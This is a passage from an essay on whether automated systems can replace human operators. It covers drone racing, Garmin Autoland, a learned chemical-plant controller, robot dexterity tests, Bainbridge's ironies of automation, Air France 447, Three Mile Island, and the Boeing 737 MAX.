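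The sensors do have to be independent. If three satellite receivers on one aircraft pick up the same imitation signals, they will all calculate much the same false position. A program that follows the majority would then reject the one inertial system that was right, and adding more receivers of the same kind would only enlarge the false majority. This common-cause failure differs from Qantas 72, where one unit was faulty and the other two were correct.

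Current airliners are vulnerable to false satellite signals largely because their designers trusted satellite data too much and let it feed the clock, the terrain warning and sometimes the inertial position. Better software and separate sensors can correct that without a pilot. People still have an advantage when the deception is new, because they can use clues that the system doesn't receive, such as another crew complaining on the radio about its clock. Engineers can supply those clues to a machine too, but only after someone has realised that they matter.

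## Whether machines control and handle things as skilfully as people

Noticing a fuel leak or a false warning helps only if a person or a machine can then act on it, such as by steering an aircraft, adjusting a valve or replacing a pump. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* recounts that in 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers already did well at chess and IQ tests but could not match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He argued that evolution had refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. If so, the skills that people find effortless would be the hardest to build into machines.

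If Moravec's paradox still holds, operators have an advantage in any job that needs physical skill. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the idea, and that it reflects which problems researchers choose to work on. Recent results only partly fit the paradox. Machines now race drones about as well as champions, and one has run part of a chemical plant for four years, but robots still fail at most attempts at ordinary manual tasks.

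### Fast control

Drone racing allows an unusually direct comparison of people and machines at fast control. Pilots fly drones through a series of gates at up to 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe an autonomous drone called Swift, which used only its own sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. The score alone is weak evidence that Swift was better, since an equally matched drone would do at least that well about one time in five. But Swift's best time was also half a second faster than any of theirs.

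Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. At 22 metres per second, Swift travels 0.9 metres before it reacts, while a drone with a human pilot travels 4.8. Swift also had a motion sensor, whereas a pilot standing on the ground cannot feel the drone turn. The pilots' one advantage in equipment was that their cameras refreshed four times as often.

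In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human champions. The organisers allowed each drone one camera and a motion sensor, and the hall had no external positioning system. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that the Delft drone completed two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final. The fastest of the three champions it beat took 19.71 seconds, in a different heat. None of the three has a recorded time for the race they lost to it, and the Delft drone has none for the final, so crashes decided the tournament as much as speed did.

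Human pilots have since beaten autonomous drones. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a race that researchers staged in an arena without external sensors, where the human pilot's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's took 5.60. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four. Dajani (2026) writes in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, published on TII's own site, that the drone flew faster laps but crashed more. In the last heat it clipped a gate and could not recover.

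Aaesha Al Shehhi, a TII researcher, told Dajani that the difference between Kim and TII's drone was the ability to recover, because Kim's drone had fallen during the contest and he had flown on. Unfamiliar lighting or disturbance from a nearby drone could also make TII's drone lose control. Kaufmann and colleagues had described similar weaknesses in Swift, which was not trained to recover from a crash. Engineers can probably train drones to do this, but more than three years after Swift's races, TII's drone still could not recover as Kim did.

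Racing also rewards risks that no airline would take. The Delft team trained several controllers, and the faster ones crashed more often. The controller that won the main time trial completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable one completed 38 of 43, and most of its failures came from hardware or development work. An airliner is easier to control because it flies much further from its physical limits, but it has to be far more reliable. The races show that machines have the necessary reactions and precision, but they don't show that machines are reliable enough.

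### An emergency landing

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but their pilots choose the airport, set up the approach and watch for faults. Garmin's Autoland, a system for light aircraft, also does those jobs if the pilot cannot. It chooses a runway, flies to it, announces the landing by radio, lands and stops. Regulators first approved it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

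Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, a date Garmin confirmed to Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 lands after Garmin Autoland activation*. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and its cabin rapidly lost pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and an automatic descent began. Autoland then flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

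Early reports said that the pilot was incapacitated, as Autoland's automated messages had indicated. The aircraft's operator corrected this. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control as a "conservative judgment". They could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so it is unclear whether Autoland saved anyone.

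Autoland handled a real emergency from the descent to the runway, including choosing where to land. But the aircraft's engines and controls were apparently working, so this was a much easier case than Qantas 32. Like the ground-collision system on fighters, Autoland is a backup for when the pilot fails, and one landing is too little evidence to estimate how often the system itself would fail.

### Steady control of a plant

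Most industrial control is slow enough for a person to do, but it never stops. An ordinary feedback controller measures something, compares it with a set value and corrects the difference, or error. The commonest kind, called PID, adds three corrections together:

valve setting = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

If a tank should be 50% full but is 48% full, and P is 2, the first term opens the inlet valve by another four percentage points. If a leak keeps the level slightly low, the accumulated error grows and the second term opens the valve further. The third term reduces the valve opening when the level is rising quickly, so the tank doesn't overfill. Engineers choose P, I and D to suit the tank.

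Such a controller normally handles one measurement and one valve. It works poorly when several valves affect several things at once. One example was a distillation tower that purifies an ingredient of synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. An ENEOS manager explains in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

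ENEOS replaced those adjustments with a learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa. It also works by feedback, but it learns its own rule for setting the valves. Engineers define a score, which might go up when the product is pure and down when the tower wastes steam. The program tries many valve settings in a simulator and gradually learns to favour those that lead to higher scores over time. It can therefore consider several measurements together and accept a small loss now to avoid a larger one later.

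In early 2022 the controller ran the tower for 35 days, in which operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments. Operators never had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Over the following year, as the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control had. It has run for more than four years without a problem that ENEOS attributes to the model. Yokogawa sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage, but ENEOS pays for the steam, so it has good reason to measure its use correctly.

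The staff did a great deal to make this work. Engineers built the simulator from plant data, checked the controller's behaviour, and retrained it when they couldn't explain what it did. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the ones they accepted by hand. Even after the controller took over, fixed rules limited its settings, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on. Operators could also switch it off, although they may be out of practice after four years of not setting those valves themselves.

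The controller took over a routine task that people had been doing less well, at one tower in a plant that still has operators. Its four years without a failure make frequent failures unlikely, but cannot rule out the rare ones that cause disasters. If the controller failed on average once every 16 months, the chance of seeing no failures in four years would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

### Work with the hands

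Robots are furthest behind people at handling objects. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten programs for controlling robot arms on 18 real tasks, such as hanging up mugs, capping a pen and plugging in a charger. All ten were trained on recordings of people doing these tasks with the arms. The best program succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while experienced people controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

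People and programs used the same arms, so the arms cannot explain the gap. The programs often made partial progress and then failed at alignment or contact. The ten programs made a hundred attempts in total to plug in the charger, and all of them failed. In a simulated task with a key, many programs failed to line up the key and pushed it in anyway.

General-purpose models have since improved on some of these results. In July, the best of the trained programs succeeded in 8.8% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks. In October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reported 26.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which had no training on the tasks, though the time limits may have differed. On real robot arms, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts. It reliably picked things up and put them down but failed completely at some tasks that required precise movement.

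Newer models are better at moving a body around than at using its hands. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs at each of ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they lifted a box, the robot squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it.

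Some of the failures reflect slowness as well as clumsiness. GPT-6 succeeded in only 29 of 660 attempts in *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated test of dexterity. All ten of its attempts to hammer a nail ended because it reached the limit on commands. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright, which a person could do in a few seconds. Better control software, with the same model, cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised the success rate from five in ten to ten in ten.

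Robots are getting better at coping with unfamiliar surroundings. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports the robot maker Figure's claim that its humanoid completed 56% of household jobs, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes it had never entered, after training on the same jobs elsewhere. New combinations of familiar actions and objects are harder. A robot program in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) averaged 87.5% in unfamiliar conditions, but succeeded only once in ten attempts at a bowl-stacking task that depended on left and right, and never at placing a tool on a towel.

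Moravec's observation therefore still describes manual work fairly well, and it even holds for some kinds of walking. When Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) asked two leading robot builders whether their machines could handle any stairs or doorway, one answered "not reliably" and the other thought the problem wasn't "totally solved". But machines have caught up with people in drone racing, which also depends on perception and movement.

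How easily a machine can practise a task may predict its skill better than how easy people find the task. A fairly simple simulator can reproduce a drone's flight, so the Delft controller could make millions of attempts before it flew. ENEOS could simulate its tower from plant data. The way a towel folds or a plug catches on the edge of a socket is much harder to simulate, and Chen and colleagues write that simulators cannot fully capture such contact. If this explanation is right, robots' hands should improve as developers find other ways for them to practise. Figure, for example, reports that training on recordings of human behaviour raised its success rate in the unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%.

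### Repairs where nobody is on site

Companies already run many small hydroelectric stations and some offshore gas platforms with nobody on site most of the time. They still send crews to inspect and repair them, because a control program can act only through the equipment that engineers have connected to it. If one of the two valves at Yokkaichi jammed, the control program could not free it. Somebody would have to find out whether the valve, its motor or its position sensor had failed, then shut off the pipe, undo bolts that may have rusted and fit a new part.

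Cameras and mobile robots can do a growing share of inspection, such as reading gauges and finding hot bearings. Repair is harder to automate because it involves tight fits, like the charger's, and each job differs from the last. Moving identical parts is much easier for a robot. BMW used one of Figure's humanoids to place more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal for welding, about one every 50 seconds of operation, according to Market Business News.

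Designers can make repairs less urgent by adding spares. Suppose a plant needs one working pump, has one spare, and each pump runs for a year on average before failing. If a mechanic on site repairs a pump within a day, the spare will fail during the repair about 0.3% of the time, and the plant will lose both pumps about once in 365 years. If a crew takes ten days to arrive and fix it, the plant will lose both about once in 37 years. With a second spare and the same ten-day repair, it will lose all three about once in 2,700 years if the pumps fail independently, but dirty fuel or a bad batch of bearings could stop all three in the same week.

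A crew that arrives ten days later cannot act in time to prevent an accident, so it is not an operator. "Unattended" plants therefore still need people because robots' hands are clumsy, but this doesn't show that anyone needs to be in the control room. The clumsiness matters more on a ship in mid-ocean, where someone has to fix a leak in the engine room before help can arrive. It hardly matters in an airliner, since nobody aboard Qantas 32 could have mended the wing. The physical skill that a pilot can still claim over a machine is closer to Kim's, the ability to regain control after something goes wrong that the machine was never trained to handle.

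## Whether a person who only monitors can take over

Minchan Kim could recover from a fall because he had been flying his drone all along. Under supervisory control, the person has only been watching, perhaps for hours, when the machine fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the operator must then do a task that only someone already at the controls could do. Strauch (2017) reported in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016.

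### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators also get the new duties of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings above and below the target. After years of monitoring, an expert may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

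Knowledge of how the plant works also fades, and people acquire it mainly by running the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The operators at Yokkaichi set the tower's two valves themselves until 2022, but their successors will not have had that experience.

The operator also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. They used this time to build up predictions and plans. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has had no time to do the same.

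Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Finally, the operator has to check decisions that a company automated because the machine makes them better, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge asked why human judgment should be good enough to overrule the machine if it was not good enough to make the decision.

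That argument is too strong, because recognising a bad answer is sometimes easier than finding a good one. A driver who cannot work out the fastest route across a city can still see that the recommended route ends at a river. But the argument holds when the person has no information that the machine lacks and is worse at using the information they both have, as with the people who judged hotel reviews.

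### Watching for something that seldom happens

The half-hour limit comes from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, after the Royal Air Force had asked him to study how well people keep watch. Participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small, equal jumps and had to report occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

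A fall of 10% is far too small to make effective monitoring impossible. But Mackworth's signals came several times an hour, whereas a power station operator may see a serious fault once in a career, so people monitoring real systems may do much worse than his volunteers.

The decline also depends on how many targets the display shows. In a later two-hour experiment, 48 men watched simulated air traffic displays with 4, 8 or 16 targets, and ten signals appeared every half hour. The men with 16 targets became slower to respond as the session went on, while those with 4 or 8 did not. Most of the slowing came from a growing number of very long delays. An average reaction time can hide these delays, even though a single one may be enough to cause an accident.

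### Losing track of the situation

A person can be awake, see an alarm at once and still not understand what is happening. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 by giving people a navigation task and automating it with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the automation had probably turned people from active into passive users of information.

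A laboratory session is too short for anyone to forget a skill, so this experiment separates losing track of the situation from losing the ability to deal with it. The two problems need different remedies, because weekly simulator practice would maintain a pilot's skill but would not help the pilot know what the aircraft had been doing for the past hour.

Strauch describes an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people controlling a system by hand also detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic controller. A person at the controls can feel when the system responds differently, as the imagined first officer in Norman's example would have felt the wheel turning.

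### Losing the skill

Pilots' skill at flying by hand depends on recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. The researchers did not assign pilots to practise more or less, so some of the link may come from better pilots choosing to fly by hand more often.

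Gan and Gan also cite simulator evidence from Casner and colleagues (2014) that pilots who rely on automation retain the physical skills of hand-flying better than the mental ones. This shifts the emphasis of Bainbridge's argument toward mental skills. A pilot who can still hold the aircraft level may have trouble working out where it is or which instrument to trust, and a test of steady flying would not reveal the problem.

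The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

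The drop is probably not due to chance, but it may have a cause other than lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in the middle of the study, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. If the AI helps, that rate should have been higher, unless the doctors had become less careful or the patients or the workload had changed.

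Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have started to look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. This habit would be as harmful as a lost skill when the system failed, but it might be easier to correct.

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a well-run organisation might let its people's skill decline. As an automatic checker improves, each hour of human practice prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their example, replacing the weakest checker with the best one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% if it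 had kept the weakest checker.

These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. They also don't show that the better checker was a bad choice, because a system can become safer while its operators become worse at taking over. Even if people never regained their skill, the organisation would detect more errors overall with the better checker as long as it was out of action less than about 19% of the time.

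### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet, with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) covers the crew's actions in the remaining four minutes and 23 seconds of the flight.

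The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft began to climb steeply and lose speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning came on and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then descended at times by more than 10,000 feet a minute until it hit the sea, killing everyone aboard.

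The original fault had almost cleared by the time the stall began. All three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. When BEA simulated the first part of the emergency without the copilot's control inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to one side, but its height and the angle of its nose changed little. The crew would therefore have done better not to raise or lower the nose for most of that first minute.

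The procedure for lost airspeed is to set a known nose angle and engine power, which keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. All three pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but not at high altitude, where the margins are smaller. Neither copilot had trained to recover from a stall at high altitude. The copilot at the controls had logged 368 hours in six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for ten minutes around each, which is only a guess, he had under six hours of hand-flying practice, none of it in cruise.

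Misleading equipment made the diagnosis harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the stall warning, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speed readings recovered and the warning started again, as if he had done something wrong. Just before the long stall warning, his display had also begun showing guidance bars again, which indicated that he should raise the nose. BEA thought he had probably followed them.

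The captain came back about a minute and a half into the emergency and had less than three minutes to work out what was happening. He needed to ask the copilots what had led up to it, but the aircraft was already falling and they said they did not understand it either. Bainbridge's operators took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a plant that was working normally. A resting pilot would face the same difficulty if called back to an airliner with one person in the cockpit, an arrangement that researchers have tried in simulators.

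Other crews have taken over successfully in situations similar to that of Air France 447, which is often treated as proof that monitors cannot. BEA examined 13 other cases of lost or false airspeed on A330s and closely related A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits. BEA could only study cases with adequate records, but a second crash would almost certainly have been noticed. In another case, in 2003, both pilots of a TAM airliner pulled the nose up as the Air France copilot did. They pushed it down when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its original altitude.

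None of the 13 crews appears to have used the official procedure, and four did not recognise the problem. The crews mostly held the aircraft steady or descended until the speed readings returned. A program could also hold a fixed nose angle and power, so these cases are weak evidence that an airliner designed to fly without pilots would need them. The program would first have to recognise that the speed readings were false. In two cases, the crew switched an autopilot back on while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

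### Three Mile Island

The crew at Three Mile Island had far more time but did not find the fault for over two hours. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system had opened, as it should, and then stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water poured out.

The emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators were watching a tank connected to the cooling system. Its water level was rising, partly because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into it. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in October 1979 that the core would have escaped damage if the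 operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

This is a very clear case of a wrongful override. The automatic system had started the right response without detecting the stuck valve. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and stopped that response, which did more harm than doing nothing would have.

The Commission put only part of the blame on the operators. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer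 at the company that built both reactors warned in a memo that the result could have been much worse at full power, but neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do.

The Three Mile Island crew finally stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew had tried it because they could think of nothing else. If the supervisor did suggest it, the person who had followed the situation for the shortest time understood it best. Bainbridge was right that an operator needs a picture of what the plant is doing, but a wrong picture can be worse than none. A newcomer can help correct it if there is time, which the captain of Air France 447 did not have.

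### When a monitor helps

Whether a monitor makes a system safer depends on how often that person rescues it and how often they cause an accident by interfering. Suppose the automation fails on a share q of occasions, such as flights, and each failure leads to an accident unless the person prevents it. The person catches a share c of the failures. On occasions when the automation is working correctly, the person wrongly overrides it and causes an accident at a rate w. Then:

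accidents per occasion without the person = q

accidents per occasion with the person = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)w

The second number is smaller only if:

qc > (1 − q)w

The left side is the rate of rescues, and the right side is the rate of wrongful overrides. In the earlier three-term account, these are the rescues that removing the operator would lose and the operator errors it would prevent. The third term, new errors, is zero here.

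Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automation fails once in 10,000 flights and the monitor catches half of the failures. The monitor helps only if harmful overrides happen on fewer than about 1 in 20,000 flights. If better automation fails once in a million flights, and a monitor with less practice catches only a fifth of the failures, the limit falls to about 1 in 5 million. A person supervising a very reliable machine therefore has very little room for error.

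As the automation improves, w can fall, because people seldom interfere with a machine they trust. This may make the limit easier to meet than it looks. But trust also makes people slower to interfere when they should, so c tends to fall too. Urging operators to be more suspicious raises both w and c.

The calculation also assumes that a missed failure and a wrongful override do equal harm. If a missed failure does 100 times as much harm, the monitor can make 100 times as many wrongful overrides, and the limit rises from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 50,000. Designers can reduce the harm from wrongful overrides by giving the monitor only mild ways to interfere. A factory worker who can stop a conveyor but not change its speed will rarely do much damage. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and at Three Mile Island the override did more harm than the original fault.

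It is also hard to prove that the limit has been met. To be 95% confident that harmful overrides happen less than once in 5 million flights, the airline industry would need to observe about 15 million flights without one. The world's airlines fly that many in a year, but a power company or an air force has far fewer occasions to observe.

### Failures that are too fast for a person

When there is no time to act, c is zero, and a monitor who ever interferes wrongly can only make things worse. Bainbridge accepted this, writing that a failure that develops within a few seconds requires a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, the plant should not be built.

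At Three Mile Island, the control rods dropped into the core automatically and stopped the nuclear reaction eight seconds after the first pump failed, before the crew could have worked out what was happening. Military designers face the same time limit, since an incoming missile may leave the crew of a Patriot battery only seconds to decide.

For slower failures, Bainbridge recommended shutting the process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. Where it is not, as in an aircraft, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. The airspeed procedure was meant to work like this, but 13 crews apparently did not use it, which suggests that occasional practice is not enough.

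An operator may be useless in a system's fast failures but valuable in its slow ones. Designers can let the automation handle the fast failures without interference and leave the slow ones to people. At Three Mile Island, a lock that kept the emergency pumps running until the pressure recovered would have prevented the worst mistake and still let the crew look for the leak.

### More automation or less

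Strauch writes that Three Mile Island led managers, designers and regulators to call for eliminating operators from such systems. Bainbridge used the same kind of evidence to argue for keeping operators and giving them more to do. Air France 447 also supports both conclusions. Proponents of removal can argue that the pilots crashed an aircraft that a simple program could have kept level, while those who want less automation can argue that the pilots failed because the autopilot had done nearly all their flying in cruise.

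BEA took the second view in its training recommendations, calling for regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wing meets the air, which would have made the stall easier to recognise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is a laboratory study of levels of control between manual and fully automatic as a way to keep operators involved.

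The evidence mostly shows that people who monitor tend to handle failures worse than people who are already in control. This is a reason to change the monitors' job, but it is consistent with either giving them more work or removing them.

When people take back some of the work, they make errors doing it. Suppose, again for illustration, that pilots flying by hand have two accidents in 10,000 flights, that the automation fails once in 10,000, and that monitors catch half of its failures. Leaving out wrongful overrides, automating every flight results in 0.5 accidents per 10,000. If pilots fly one flight in ten by hand, and the practice helps them catch 80% of the failures on the others, the total falls to 0.38. But if the automation is ten times as reliable, the same change raises the total from 0.05 to about 0.22, because the hand-flown flights now cause most of the accidents.

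When automation is very reliable, operators have to practise mainly in simulators. Simulators can reproduce only faults that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Regulators require some practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts every three months to keep their licences active, and airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, according to Gan and Gan. Neither requirement ensures practice at taking over, because an operator can spend a whole shift watching a plant that runs normally, and take-offs and landings don't teach pilots to handle a stall in cruise. Reactor operators also have to pass a yearly test and rehearse certain emergencies, which is closer to practising a takeover. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely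 needs intervention, may require the most spending on training the people who watch it.

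## Errors made by designers, maintainers and software

A plant with nobody in the control room has no operators to train in monitoring, but people still specify its software, fit its sensors and repair its valves. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *InSight-R* that "unmanned" does not mean free of human error in nuclear power, and Bainbridge made much the same point about automation in general. Opponents of removing people often conclude that it only shifts human error from operators to designers.

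The errors that remain may be rarer or more common than the ones they replace. Some of them are not caused by removing people. A mechanic can leave tape over an airliner's sensors whether or not the airliner has pilots, so removing the pilots does not add that error. It may remove the last people who could have noticed the tape, but that counts as losing a chance to catch an error, not as adding a new one.

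### Who is left

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) collects failures from aviation, spaceflight, industry and medicine. The cases include errors by nearly everyone who works on an automated system.

| Who | What they can get wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiers, who decide what the machine should do | Overlooking a situation | The Ariane 5 rocket failed at launch because its guidance software still suited the path of the Ariane 4 |
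| Programmers | Writing code that misbehaves in rare conditions | Defective software gave a Boeing 777 false speed data, and it climbed 3,000 feet on its own |
| Testers | Assuming that someone else has checked | Nobody tested a launcher's software with the data it would actually use, and a Milstar satellite was lost |
| People who prepare or label data | Using inconsistent names | A chart called a radio beacon "R", but typing R into a Boeing 757's computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft hit a mountain near Cali |
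| Installers | Putting a part in a bad place | A ship's satellite antenna cable frayed where sailors walked over it, and the ship ran aground |
| Maintainers | Skipping steps | A trainee took a shortcut when tightening an airliner's control cables, and the crew could not lower the nose after take-off |
| Remote staff | Following an outdated procedure | Nobody told the ground controllers of the SOHO spacecraft about a changed procedure, and they lost contact with it |

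People who label a model's training data can cause a less visible kind of error. If tired labellers mislabel 1% of pictures at random, the model can still learn the right pattern from the other 99%. But if their instructions don't mention mobility scooters and they all label people riding them as vehicles, the model will learn to do the same.

An accident can happen even when every part works as specified, as one did at a British chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It held the cooling water at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the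 air. Leaving the controls alone is sensible when a process is steady, but nobody had considered a fault occurring halfway through a change.

Sheridan and Nadler sorted the causes into design, procedures, management and training. They give the number of accidents as 37 in their abstract, but their list has 38 entries, and they assigned more than one kind of cause to 29 of those. They chose the cases for their lessons and included video-recorder remote controls, so the list shows the range of causes but not how common each one is. It does refute the strictest version of the case for removing people, since Ariane 5 failed with no operator aboard.

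### The Boeing 737 MAX

The larger engines on the 737 MAX tended to push its nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with MCAS, a program that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that the original version could act on a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle sensors if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

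On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX leaving Jakarta was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Maintenance errors helped cause the crash. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the repaired sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, and nobody detected the error before the aircraft flew. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* adds that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights, and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

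A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down commands, the captain switched off the motor that moves the tail. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about some of the warnings but apparently not about the nose-down commands, and the next crew did not know about them.

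The second crash came on 10 March 2019, soon after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. This crew also switched off the tail motor, but the tail was already tilted so far that they had to keep pulling back to stay level. Flight data suggest the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief nose-up adjustments, MCAS acted once more, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people aboard.

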